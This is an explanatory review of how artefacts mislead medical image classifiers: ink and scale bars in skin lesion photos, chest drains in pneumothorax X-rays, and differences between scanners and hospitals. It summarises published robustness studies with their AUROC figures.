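Adding the bars digitally changed nothing else in the picture. However, a digital bar does not pick up the lighting, blur or gel of a real photograph, so the network may have responded partly to its unnatural sharpness. The ink experiment avoided this problem by using real ink, but its second photographs may also have differed slightly in angle or lighting.

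The two experiments probably used the same lesions, because they have the same trial registration number and the same numbers of moles and melanomas. If so, the evidence about sensitivity comes from just 23 melanomas, too few for either experiment to reliably detect a small increase in missed cancers.

### Dark corners and image quality

Dark corners affected Moleanalyzer-Pro less. Researchers digitally added dark corners of three sizes to pictures of 233 lesions. Small and medium ones made little difference. With large ones, the software flagged 21 of the 173 benign lesions, up from 6, and 58 of the 60 malignant lesions, up from 54, though chance could explain the second increase.

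Large dark corners raised the network's scores but barely changed how well it ranked the lesions. The AUROC was 0.961 without dark corners and 0.962 with large ones. The next table compares the three marks, again assuming that 5% of a clinic's lesions are malignant.

| Mark | Specificity without mark | Specificity with mark | AUROC without mark | AUROC with mark | PPV without mark | PPV with mark |
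|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentian violet ink | 84.1% | 45.8% | 0.969 | 0.922 | 24% | 9% |
| Four harmful scale bars | 87.9% | 0–43.9% | 0.953 | 0.520 for the worst | 27% | 4–8% |
| Large dark corners | 96.5% | 87.9% | 0.961 | 0.962 | 58% | 30% |

Even the relatively mild effect of large dark corners would halve the positive predictive value (PPV), because benign lesions greatly outnumber malignant ones. The rows are not a strict ranking of the marks, because the dark-corner test used different lesions and included malignant lesions in general.

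Nobody outside the company knows how many of the network's training images had dark corners, or what diagnoses those images had. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, by contrast, describes a network trained on 6,126 images without artefacts and tested on 4,124 images with dark corners. When the researchers added artificial dark corners to the training images, the network performed better, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. They concluded that it had learned to ignore dark corners instead of treating them as a sign of melanoma. This suggests that dark corners can raise a network's melanoma scores even when none of its training images had them.

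An observation by Bissoto and colleagues offers a possible reason. They chose pictures with various artefacts and, for each one, found the other pictures that a skin classifier represented most similarly. The classifier appeared to respond to oval outlines, which could come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. It had not grouped the pictures simply by whether they had dark corners or ink. Such a classifier might respond to a dark ring around the picture as it would to a large lesion. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers selected the examples by hand and judged the similarities by eye.

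Whether dark corners are familiar to a network depends heavily on its training collection. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) labelled artefacts in three public collections. They found dark corners in 92.0% of images in PH2, a small collection from a Portuguese hospital, but in only 1.7% of those in Derm7pt, which comes from a teaching atlas. They also found them in 32.7% of the 19,000 images they labelled from ISIC 2019. These figures count any visible dark corner, however small, whereas only large ones caused problems for Moleanalyzer-Pro.

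Changes that affect the whole picture can also disrupt a classifier. In *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, Maron, Schlager and colleagues (2021) corrupted and perturbed dermoscopic images from a Munich collection. All four CNN designs they tested were susceptible to both kinds of change. Because they altered the images themselves, the changes resemble unseen artefacts more than shortcuts. The researchers released the images without the correct diagnoses to keep the benchmark separate from training data.

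### Classifying pictures with the lesion removed

The tests described so far add something to a picture. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) instead removed the lesion and checked whether a network could still learn the diagnosis from what was left. They used 2,594 images from ISIC and 872 from the teaching atlas, and altered the training and test images in the same way.

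The researchers first blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible. They then covered the outline with a black box, which still revealed the lesion's approximate size. Finally, they enlarged any box smaller than 250 by 250 pixels to that size. In a 299 by 299 pixel image, a box that size covers about 70% of the picture and leaves almost nothing that a dermatologist would use.

In a follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues repeated these steps after replacing everything around the lesion with the average of the training images. This removed most of the information in the surrounding skin and artefacts. The results for networks trained and tested on ISIC were as follows:

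| What the network received | AUROC with real surroundings | AUROC with average surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Box over about 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With the large box, the network still reached an AUROC of 0.711. Completely black pictures gave 0.50, as expected, so the remaining pixels must have contained useful information. Networks trained on ISIC also reached 0.715 on the atlas images with the large box. The clues they used therefore worked in both collections, which may share some biases.

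The 2019 paper compares these results with an AUROC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists who judged 100 images through an online questionnaire. The comparison is not fair, because the doctors and networks judged different sets of images. The atlas in particular contains many clear teaching examples. A standard medical checklist reached an AUROC of 0.917 on it, using features that experts had recorded for each lesion.

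The second column of results shows that replacing the surrounding skin and artefacts lowered the AUROC with the large box from 0.711 to 0.598, removing about half of the network's advantage over guessing. The rest may have come from the box itself, since its visible part still depended on the lesion's position and, for very large lesions, on its size. Bissoto and colleagues found signs that networks trained on covered lesions relied on both.

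The effect was smaller when the lesion was visible. Replacing the surroundings then lowered the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.815, and some of that drop may come from losing real medical information in the nearby skin. A network that can diagnose from the background alone may rely on it less when the image also shows the lesion.

The follow-up also used "trap sets" to test how much harm such reliance could do. The researchers exaggerated the links between diagnosis and the seven kinds of artefact they had marked by hand in the training images, and reversed those links in the test images. One network scored 0.526 on the trap test but 0.785 on ordinary atlas images. A smaller network scored 0.447 on the trap test, so it ranked benign lesions above malignant ones more often than not.

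These results are for artefacts that were strongly correlated with the diagnosis. The correlations in real collections are weaker, so the results show how bad the errors can become rather than their usual size. The networks could detect the artefacts, since similar networks trained to find rulers or ink instead of cancer reached AUROCs of about 0.98.

### Tests of newer versions

The ink and scale-bar experiments tested versions of Moleanalyzer-Pro from 2021 or earlier. No published study appears to have repeated either experiment on a newer version, so whether newer versions have the same weakness is unclear. The most relevant recent evidence is about the product's general performance in clinics.

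In *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025) tested version 3.4.1.0 of the network at two skin cancer clinics in Queensland, Australia. Between September 2021 and August 2024, the clinics recruited 325 patients with 373 lesions that doctors suspected were melanoma. The doctors photographed each lesion and then removed it for laboratory diagnosis. They requested the network's score only after the consultation, so it did not influence their decisions.

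The network flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas and 120 of the 259 other lesions, for a sensitivity of 63.2% and a specificity of 53.7%. The AUROC was about 0.61 at both clinics. Miller and colleagues note that American and European studies of the same product reported sensitivities of 81.6% to 97.1% and specificities of 78.8% to 88.9%.

The Australian study did not compare pictures with and without ink or rulers, so its poor results are not evidence that artefacts caused the errors. The choice of lesions could explain much of the difference. Every lesion had looked suspicious to an experienced doctor, which excluded most of the easy benign cases. Three-quarters of the melanomas were still confined to the top layer of the skin, and none of the invasive ones was thicker than 1 mm. Miller and colleagues also suggest that the training images may not suit every population.

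Given these results, a clinic like those in Queensland could not expect the 84% specificity that the network achieved on ink-free pictures in 2019. It also could not estimate the effect of ink by subtracting the same 38 percentage points from 53.7%. The network was already flagging nearly half of the benign lesions, so there would be fewer correct answers for ink to change.

Recent research models can still rely on the area around a lesion. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained a CNN on HAM10000 and produced heat maps of the areas that influenced its predictions. Rulers dominated the maps unless software suppressed them. The researchers then retrained the network on copies of the images with synthetic skin of various tones around each lesion. Accuracy stayed about the same, but errors caused by changes in the background fell by a factor of almost four. The study does not provide a new estimate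 for rulers or ink, because heat maps do not show how often removing a ruler would change a diagnosis, and the retraining experiment varied skin tone instead of rulers.

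## How much do tubes and implanted devices change chest X-ray predictions?

Pneumothorax classifiers trained on public data do much worse on patients without a chest drain. In most tests, their AUROC was 0.08 to 0.17 lower for these patients than for those with one, and in one comparison two models did no better than chance. A commercial system trained with more detailed labels did not show this weakness. These results all concern chest drains, which are common in training images and linked to the disease. Researchers have tested unfamiliar devices much less.

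### Patients without a drain

Doctors insert a drain after diagnosing a pneumothorax, so a model that relies on drains is good at finding patients who have already been diagnosed. Patients with an undiagnosed pneumothorax most need an automatic warning, and they do not have a drain yet.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a copy of CheXNet trained on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. They then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set came with a drain. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

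The overall figure hid the weakness because 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. If both groups are compared with the same negative images, the overall AUROC is an average weighted by the size of each group:

$$A_{\text{overall}} = \pi A_{\text{drain}} + (1-\pi) A_{\text{no drain}}$$

Here *π* is the share of pneumothoraces with a drain. A test set with a higher *π* gives a higher overall AUROC even if the model is no better at finding pneumothoraces without a drain.

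The positive predictive value was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without, but some of this difference comes from the sizes of the two groups. There were four times as many pneumothoraces with drains, so the same number of false alarms lowers the value more for the smaller group. If both values count the same false alarms, a model that detected both groups equally well would have scored 0.69 on patients without drains.

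Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used software to group the pneumothorax images by the model's internal features. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a group where the model made few errors, but in 17% of those in a group where it made many. This does not prove that the drains caused the difference in errors, since treated and untreated patients may differ in other ways.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*. They trained new models on CheXpert and tested them on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, using test sets of 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 without. None of the negative images had a drain. On CheXpert, the AUROC fell from 0.85 when all the pneumothorax images had drains to 0.77 when none did. On ChestX-ray14, it fell from 0.81 to 0.66.

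More training data of the same kind improved performance on both groups but did little to narrow the gap between them. As the training set grew from 4,000 to 24,000 images, the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.08 on CheXpert and from 0.17 to 0.16 on ChestX-ray14.

A model that relies on drains can also perform differently across patient groups defined by other traits, such as sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that how well a model detected pneumothorax on CheXpert differed significantly between men and women, who had drains at different rates. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the data by drain.

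### Drains in patients without a pneumothorax

A drain often stays in place after the lung has re-expanded, and doctors then use X-rays to check whether the pneumothorax has gone. A model that relies on drains would raise false alarms in these patients. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues could not detect such false alarms because the negative images in their test sets had no drains.

In 2020, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues at the university hospital in Munich tested both kinds of error in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*. They collected 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,652 of which showed a pneumothorax. They recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether the patient had a thoracic tube (chest drain). They tested CheXNet and a second model, both trained on public data with labels extracted from reports.

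CheXNet's AUROC was 0.765 for pneumothorax on one side of the chest. It rose to 0.875 for large pneumothoraces with a tube compared with negative images without one. But neither model could distinguish pneumothoraces without a tube from negative images with one. These patients may be a minority, but they include the untreated patients whom a warning could help and the treated patients whose lungs have recovered.

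A difference in size between pneumothoraces with and without tubes is unlikely to explain these results. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, a follow-up by Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), gives counts for 677 one-sided pneumothoraces from the same hospital. Tubes were present in 75% of the small ones, 78% of the medium and 72% of the large, so those with tubes were not generally larger.

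The follow-up tested whether more precise training labels would help. Medical students and radiologists outlined the edge of the collapsed lung in training images, and the models learned to locate the pneumothorax as well as detect it. Outlines were available for 47% of the positive training images for a prototype called Algorithm 1 and for all of them for Algorithm 2. The table compares these models with the earlier ones.

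| Model and test images | AUROC with drain | AUROC without drain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet copy, ChestX-ray14 (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| CheXpert models, CheXpert (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| CheXpert models, ChestX-ray14 (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Algorithm 1, Munich (Rueckel and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
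| Algorithm 2, Munich (Rueckel and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

Algorithm 2 depended much less on tubes, but the outlines may not be the only reason. More than half of its training images came from hospitals and clinics instead of public collections, and about 3% came from the Munich hospital. Those Munich images included patients with and without tubes in both the positive and negative groups, which would also weaken the shortcut. Algorithm 1 had outlines for nearly half of its positive images and still failed completely when only the negative images had tubes.

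Algorithm 2 still depended somewhat on tubes, especially for pneumothoraces smaller than 1 cm. Rueckel and colleagues suggest this is because many of the smallest ones could not be outlined, so the model had few to learn from. The remaining errors matter because the hospital took an average of 90 minutes to report an X-ray with a pneumothorax. Software could shorten that wait by moving urgent images to the front of the queue, but only if it recognised the untreated patients.

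### A commercial system with a different result

*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same weakness in Annalise CXR, a commercial product from the Australian company Annalise.ai. Three specialist radiologists labelled each of 2,557 chest X-ray studies. The product's AUROC for simple pneumothorax (one that has not pushed the centre of the chest to one side) was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in studies without a drain.

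The second figure, based on 65 pneumothoraces, is good evidence that the system can detect pneumothorax without relying on a drain, since no patient in that comparison had one.

The training labels most likely explain the difference. Annalise CXR was trained to report 124 findings, with drains as a separate finding. A network trained to label drains and pneumothorax separately is more likely to learn features that distinguish them. Seah and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. Of the four subgroups they tested, the AUROC fell most, to 0.968, in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup that the training labels had not covered. However, a pneumothorax is also harder to see in a patient who is lying down.

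*Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) later found that version 2.0 of the product detected breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous catheters with AUROCs above 0.99. This fits the same explanation, although the study did not test chest drains. Devices could still have interfered with some of the product's judgements. It failed to flag ten badly positioned breathing tubes, and all ten patients also had a feeding tube or an endoscope.

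To create the no-drain subgroup in the 2021 test, Seah and colleagues removed every study with a drain, including 179 without a simple pneumothorax. They therefore did not report how well the system distinguished patients with an untreated pneumothorax from patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, the comparison on which the Munich models failed. Such pairs make up only about 3% of those used to calculate the overall AUROC, so the system could do badly on them and still score 0.981.

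The Munich images were also harder because every patient was lying down, while most pneumothoraces in the Annalise test were in upright patients. The Annalise result shows that a classifier need not depend on drains. But the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the result does not show that the product would do equally well in a new hospital. Most of the researchers also worked for the company.

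### Editing the X-ray

Comparing patients with and without drains always leaves some doubt about what else differs between them. A counterfactual image, a copy with only one thing changed, can reduce that doubt. Real counterfactual chest X-rays are hard to obtain because nobody can insert and remove a drain just for an experiment.

*RadEdit* describes a way to make X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax, using a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The researchers started with X-rays from CANDID-PTX, a pneumothorax collection in which only about 1% of the images show this combination. They marked the pneumothorax as the region for the program to change and the drain as the region to preserve. After discarding poor edits, they had about 630 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with 16 in the real test set.

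A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX correctly classified 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones. Every edited image should have been negative, so the classifier raised a false alarm in about 82% of them. A second classifier, trained on a different dataset to outline both pneumothoraces and drains, correctly classified 93.7% of the real images and 81.7% of the edited ones.

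The second classifier's results help to show that the edits removed the pneumothorax. If obvious traces had remained, this classifier should have labelled most of the edited images positive too. Fainter traces could still account for some of the errors. The two classifiers were trained on different images and for different tasks, so the experiment does not show which difference made the second one more reliable.

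The researchers had to protect the drain during editing because the image generator had learned the same association between drains and pneumothorax as the classifiers. When they used LANCE, an earlier editing technique that relies only on a text instruction, removing the pneumothorax could also remove the drain. Images edited without this protection would have made a biased classifier look better than it was.

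Most later editing studies changed something other than a device. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added a single disease, such as a lung mass or fluid around the lung, to X-rays whose reports mentioned no abnormality. This also changed the predictions for other diseases in all four existing models they tested. In Ark+, the least affected model overall, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentiles.

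Some of those higher scores may have been correct. Radiologists who checked the edited images found an enlarged heart in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs. For most other conditions, the figure was 35% to 50%. The radiologists judged 93% of the images realistic, but did not rate any real X-rays for comparison. A generator that adds or removes a pacemaker could make similar unrequested changes, so an experiment on devices would need the same kind of check.

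*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tests a different shortcut in a more controlled way: the view from which the X-ray appears to have been taken. The researchers trained a classifier to detect fluid around the lung and varied how closely the view matched the diagnosis across ten levels of bias. By comparing its predictions on original and edited images, they found a reliance on the view that ordinary accuracy measures missed. They also used edited images to train less biased classifiers, and tested these with a separate generator because a classifier could otherwise have appeared robust just by learning to agree with the first generator's edits.

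### Devices absent from training

Because the main public collections contain both tubes and pacemakers, models trained on them are of little use for studying unfamiliar devices. The closest test of an unfamiliar device is another *RadEdit* experiment, which added pacemakers to X-rays of healthy patients. It tested a model that outlines the lungs, trained on a small collection of X-rays from mostly healthy people, in which pacemakers would have been rare or absent. The model's Dice score, which ranges from 0 when the predicted and true lung areas do not overlap to 100 when they match perfectly, fell from 97.4 to 85.0. The model tended to trace around the pacemaker as if the lung ended there.

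A model trained on a larger collection with many kinds of abnormality had a smaller drop, from 95.5 to 87.3. This suggests that more varied training images help but do not remove the problem. Some of the remaining drop could come from flaws in the edits or from the pacemaker hiding part of the lung.

Outlining a lung is also a different task from diagnosing a disease. A pacemaker could affect either one without affecting the other, since a diagnosis may depend on features unrelated to the outline. The small effect of unseen squares in Boland and colleagues' experiments therefore doesn't show how much a real pacemaker would affect a diagnosis.

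A tube could also mislead a model even if tubes were not linked to the diagnosis in its training data. The edge of a collapsed lung appears on an X-ray as a thin line, and so can the side of a tube. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists thoracic tubes among the known causes of false pneumothorax alarms, together with skin folds, rib edges and gas in the stomach. Skin folds, unlike chest drains, are not a treatment for pneumothorax, so they probably cause false alarms because of how they look. Drains may cause some of their false alarms for the same reason.

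### What doctors already knew

Drains are only one sign of what doctors already know about a patient. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) asked how much of a model's accuracy might come from such signs. They used MIMIC-CXR, which links X-rays from a Boston hospital to patients' medical records.

First, they trained text classifiers to predict the findings of an X-ray from notes written after the patient's earlier hospital stays. The pneumothorax classifier reached an AUROC of 0.712 without using any image. They then paired each X-ray that showed a pneumothorax with one that did not, choosing patients whose risk, as predicted from their notes, was almost the same. After this matching, guessing a patient's history from the image could no longer help a model separate the two groups.

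An image classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.879 on the ordinary test set to 0.722 on the matched pairs, a loss of about 40% of its advantage over random guessing (0.5). For fluid around the lung, the AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.85.

The matching kept nearly all the positive images but selected negative images from high-risk patients, whose lungs may look abnormal for other reasons. Wang and colleagues point out that these images could be harder to classify, so the drop does not show that 40% of the accuracy came from recognising patients whose diagnosis was already known. A second method, which gave some patients more weight instead of matching them, produced smaller drops, which were statistically significant for only 6 of the 13 findings.

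The study could also underestimate the effect of drains. The notes came from earlier hospital stays, so they would not include a drain inserted during the current one. Two patients could have the same risk according to their notes even though only one had a drain in the X-ray. To answer the question directly, researchers would need to know when each patient's pneumothorax was diagnosed, so that they could test the model only on X-rays taken before then.

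### Errors in the drain labels

Comparing results for patients with and without a chest drain requires knowing which patients had one. Public X-ray collections generally do not record this, so researchers have to add the labels themselves, and recent studies often use software for this.

People have labelled drains in 3,709 ChestX-ray14 images with a pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues needed labels for the other images too, so they used the output of a network trained on the human labels. They looked at five images themselves and found that the network had missed a drain in three. They do not describe the five as a random sample, and five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a reason to distrust the network's labels.

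Their totals suggest that the software also marks drains that aren't there. It marked a drain in 10,494 of the 22,931 test images without a pneumothorax, or 46%. The 2021 study found tubes in only 13% of such images from Munich, even though the patients there were often seriously ill. The software may be mistaking other tubes for chest drains.

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector trained on the same human labels. It found every drain in its test images and was right 97.1% of the time. But those labels cover only patients with a pneumothorax, so the test does not directly measure how well the detector works on patients without one. The researchers also applied it to those patients, and they acknowledge that the labels it produced may contain errors.

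Another approach is to discard uncertain cases. For CheXpert, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) kept only images that a drain detector scored very high or very low. This should reduce labelling errors, but it also favours drains that are easy to see, and the final test set had only 100 images.

Random errors in labelling drains usually make a model look less dependent on them than it is. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 60% of those without. If one drain label in five is wrong in each group, the measured figures become 84% and 66%, and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18. Non-random errors could shift the results either way. For example, if the labelling software mostly misses faint drains, the "no drain" group will contain treated patients whose drains the model may also have missed.

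Even human labels may differ on how often drains appear. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothoraces in their test set. By the formula above, that would imply an overall AUROC of 0.91, but they reported 0.87. The human labels that Pedersen and colleagues used put the share at 63% for ChestX-ray14's test images, which would imply 0.88. The two groups may have used different images or disagreed about what counts as a drain.

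The diagnoses are uncertain too. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to label 650 cases twice, once from the X-ray alone and once from the written report alone. Switching between the two sets of labels changed the models' measured performance and which model performed best.

These problems weaken the recent studies more than the original finding. A radiologist labelled the drains for Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, and the Munich team also relied on human labels. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two students with no medical imaging experience label CheXpert, but the students discarded any image they could not agree on.

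## How much do different scanners and hospitals change predictions?

In two large studies of chest X-rays, moving a classifier to another hospital or another manufacturer's machine lowered its AUROC by 0.02 to 0.12. COVID-19 classifiers trained on mismatched collections of X-rays lost about half of their predictive performance. For MRI and CT, the effect ranges from no measurable change to a drop to chance performance in one prostate model. The scanner explains only part of these drops, because a new hospital also has different patients, a different rate of disease and often a different way of labelling images.

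### What differs between machines

An X-ray machine sends a beam through the patient to a detector, and software turns the detector's readings into a picture. The beam's energy, dose and angle all affect how the X-ray looks, as does measurement noise (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*). Manufacturers then process the picture in their own ways, for example by sharpening edges or raising contrast, and often keep the details secret.

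In CT, a filter called the reconstruction kernel makes the image smoother or sharper, and slices can be thinner or thicker. In MRI, timing settings control how bright one tissue appears next to another. Hospitals also store images at different resolutions and compression levels. Some hospitals add text to the image, and technicians often place a metal letter beside the patient to mark left or right.

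The choice of machine can also depend on the patient. Staff take portable X-ray units to patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, so portable X-rays differ from others in both the equipment used and how ill the patients are.

Letters and text, like a ruler, occupy one spot in the image. Most other differences between scanners and hospitals affect the whole image, because every pixel comes from the same detector and goes through the same processing. If a scanner raised all 49 cells of a feature map by only 0.41, the prediction would change as much as it did with ink in the earlier worked example, and cropping the image would not help.

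### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained copies of CheXNet on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested each copy on X-rays of new patients from these two hospitals and on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

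| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The models trained at the NIH and Mount Sinai each did worse on X-rays from the other site. Neither drop is likely to be due to chance. The smaller drops in Indiana could be, because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

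The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on each hospital separately. This is possible because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. A model can therefore do well on the combined set just by recognising the hospital. If it ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one and ignores the lungs, then

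$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

where *a* is Mount Sinai's share of the positive X-rays and *b* its share of the negative ones. These shares were about 91% and 20%, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and measured 0.861.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal letters were strong clues, but the network could identify the hospital without them. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of each image's 49 regions were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

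Training on images from a single hospital does not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of machine was a clue to the diagnosis.

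To test whether such clues affect training, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on both training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
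| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the models scored on new patients from the same two hospitals. Their scores did not improve on patients from Indiana. The AUROC there may have fallen, but there were so few cases of pneumonia that the confidence intervals overlap. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the models did about equally well on patients from those hospitals and from Indiana.

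### COVID-19 classifiers and source markers

This problem is most extreme when all the diseased patients come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, because any difference between the sources, medical or not, then matches the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that many early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on such data. They built a similar dataset from 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific articles and websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH.

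Their models did very well on held-out images from the same dataset, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset. This was less expected, because the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region and research team, although they were from two separate collections taken at different times.

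To find out what the models had learned, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left or right markers between X-rays that were positive and negative for COVID-19. A marker in the style common among positive images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and a marker from the negative images lowered them. Both changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the models used differences in how patients were positioned.

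The models may also have used some real signs of disease. When another network altered negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, it made the lungs look denser, as COVID-19 can, but it also changed markers and image borders.

Half the performance survived the move to a new dataset, but that half may not all have come from signs in the lungs. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a model could use it in either. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the performance. They did not measure how much each clue contributed, so the size of that minority is uncertain.

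Some datasets contain fewer of these clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that look for one kind of clue at a time. It reports that differences in sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A negative result rules out only the clues that the networks were built to find.

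### Comparing manufacturers

Guo and colleagues compared manufacturers more directly, using seven public datasets of X-rays, CT and MRI. For each dataset, they trained one model on images from one manufacturer and another on the remaining images, then tested both on both groups. They repeated each experiment ten times. Performance was lower on the unfamiliar machines in 11 of 14 comparisons. The average AUROC drop was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for chest X-rays and 0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues think CT was affected least because its settings are more standardised.

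These averages compare one model on two groups of patients, and one group may be harder to diagnose. Rearranging the results to compare two models on the same test images removes that difference in difficulty.

| Test images | Model trained on the same manufacturer group | Model trained on the other group | AUROC difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, manufacturer 3 | 0.898 | 0.801 | 0.097 |
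| Chest X-ray, manufacturer 5 | 0.917 | 0.880 | 0.037 |
| Prostate MRI, Siemens | 0.791 | 0.657 | 0.134 |
| Prostate MRI, other manufacturers | 0.692 | 0.505 | 0.187 |
| Lung nodule CT, GE | 0.932 | 0.895 | 0.037 |
| Lung nodule CT, other manufacturers | 0.943 | 0.900 | 0.043 |

The study's worst result came from a prostate model trained on Siemens images, whose AUROC fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on images from other machines. A model trained on images from those other machines reached only 0.692 on the same test. About a third of the drop therefore came from test images that were harder for both models, and the rest came from differences in training.

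The task was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, all from one large hospital in Brazil. Using a single hospital reduces differences in patients and labels but does not remove them, since its machines may serve different departments, as they did at Mount Sinai. The two models were also trained on images from different patients, and possibly on different numbers of images.

A more recent benchmark also found modest performance on unfamiliar prostate scans. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of research from the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine*, reports that a conventionally trained model reached an AUROC of 0.613 when grading prostate cancers. The best of six training methods designed for unfamiliar scanners reached 0.678. We can't tell how much performance dropped without the corresponding figures for familiar scanners.

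### Liver MRI on an unseen scanner

Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, studied 460 MRI examinations from three scanners. The task was to grade liver scarring (fibrosis) on a four-stage scale that ends in cirrhosis. Because the results are for MRI, the sizes of the effects may not apply to chest X-rays.

Many studies pool images from all their scanners before splitting them into training and test sets. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns that testing this way does not measure performance at a new centre. Pritha and colleagues compared this pooled test with a stricter one, in which they trained on images from two scanners and tested on images from the third. Their main measure was the C index, the chance that, of two patients from the same scanner, the model gives the higher score to the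 one with more scarring. As with AUROC, a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A neural network's C index fell from 0.750 in the mixed test to 0.646 on unseen scanners. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell from 0.723 to 0.561. The neural network was only slightly better in the mixed test but clearly better on unseen scanners. Some of each drop may come from having less training data. For example, excluding the scanner with the most examinations left 230 for training, compared with 368 in the mixed test.

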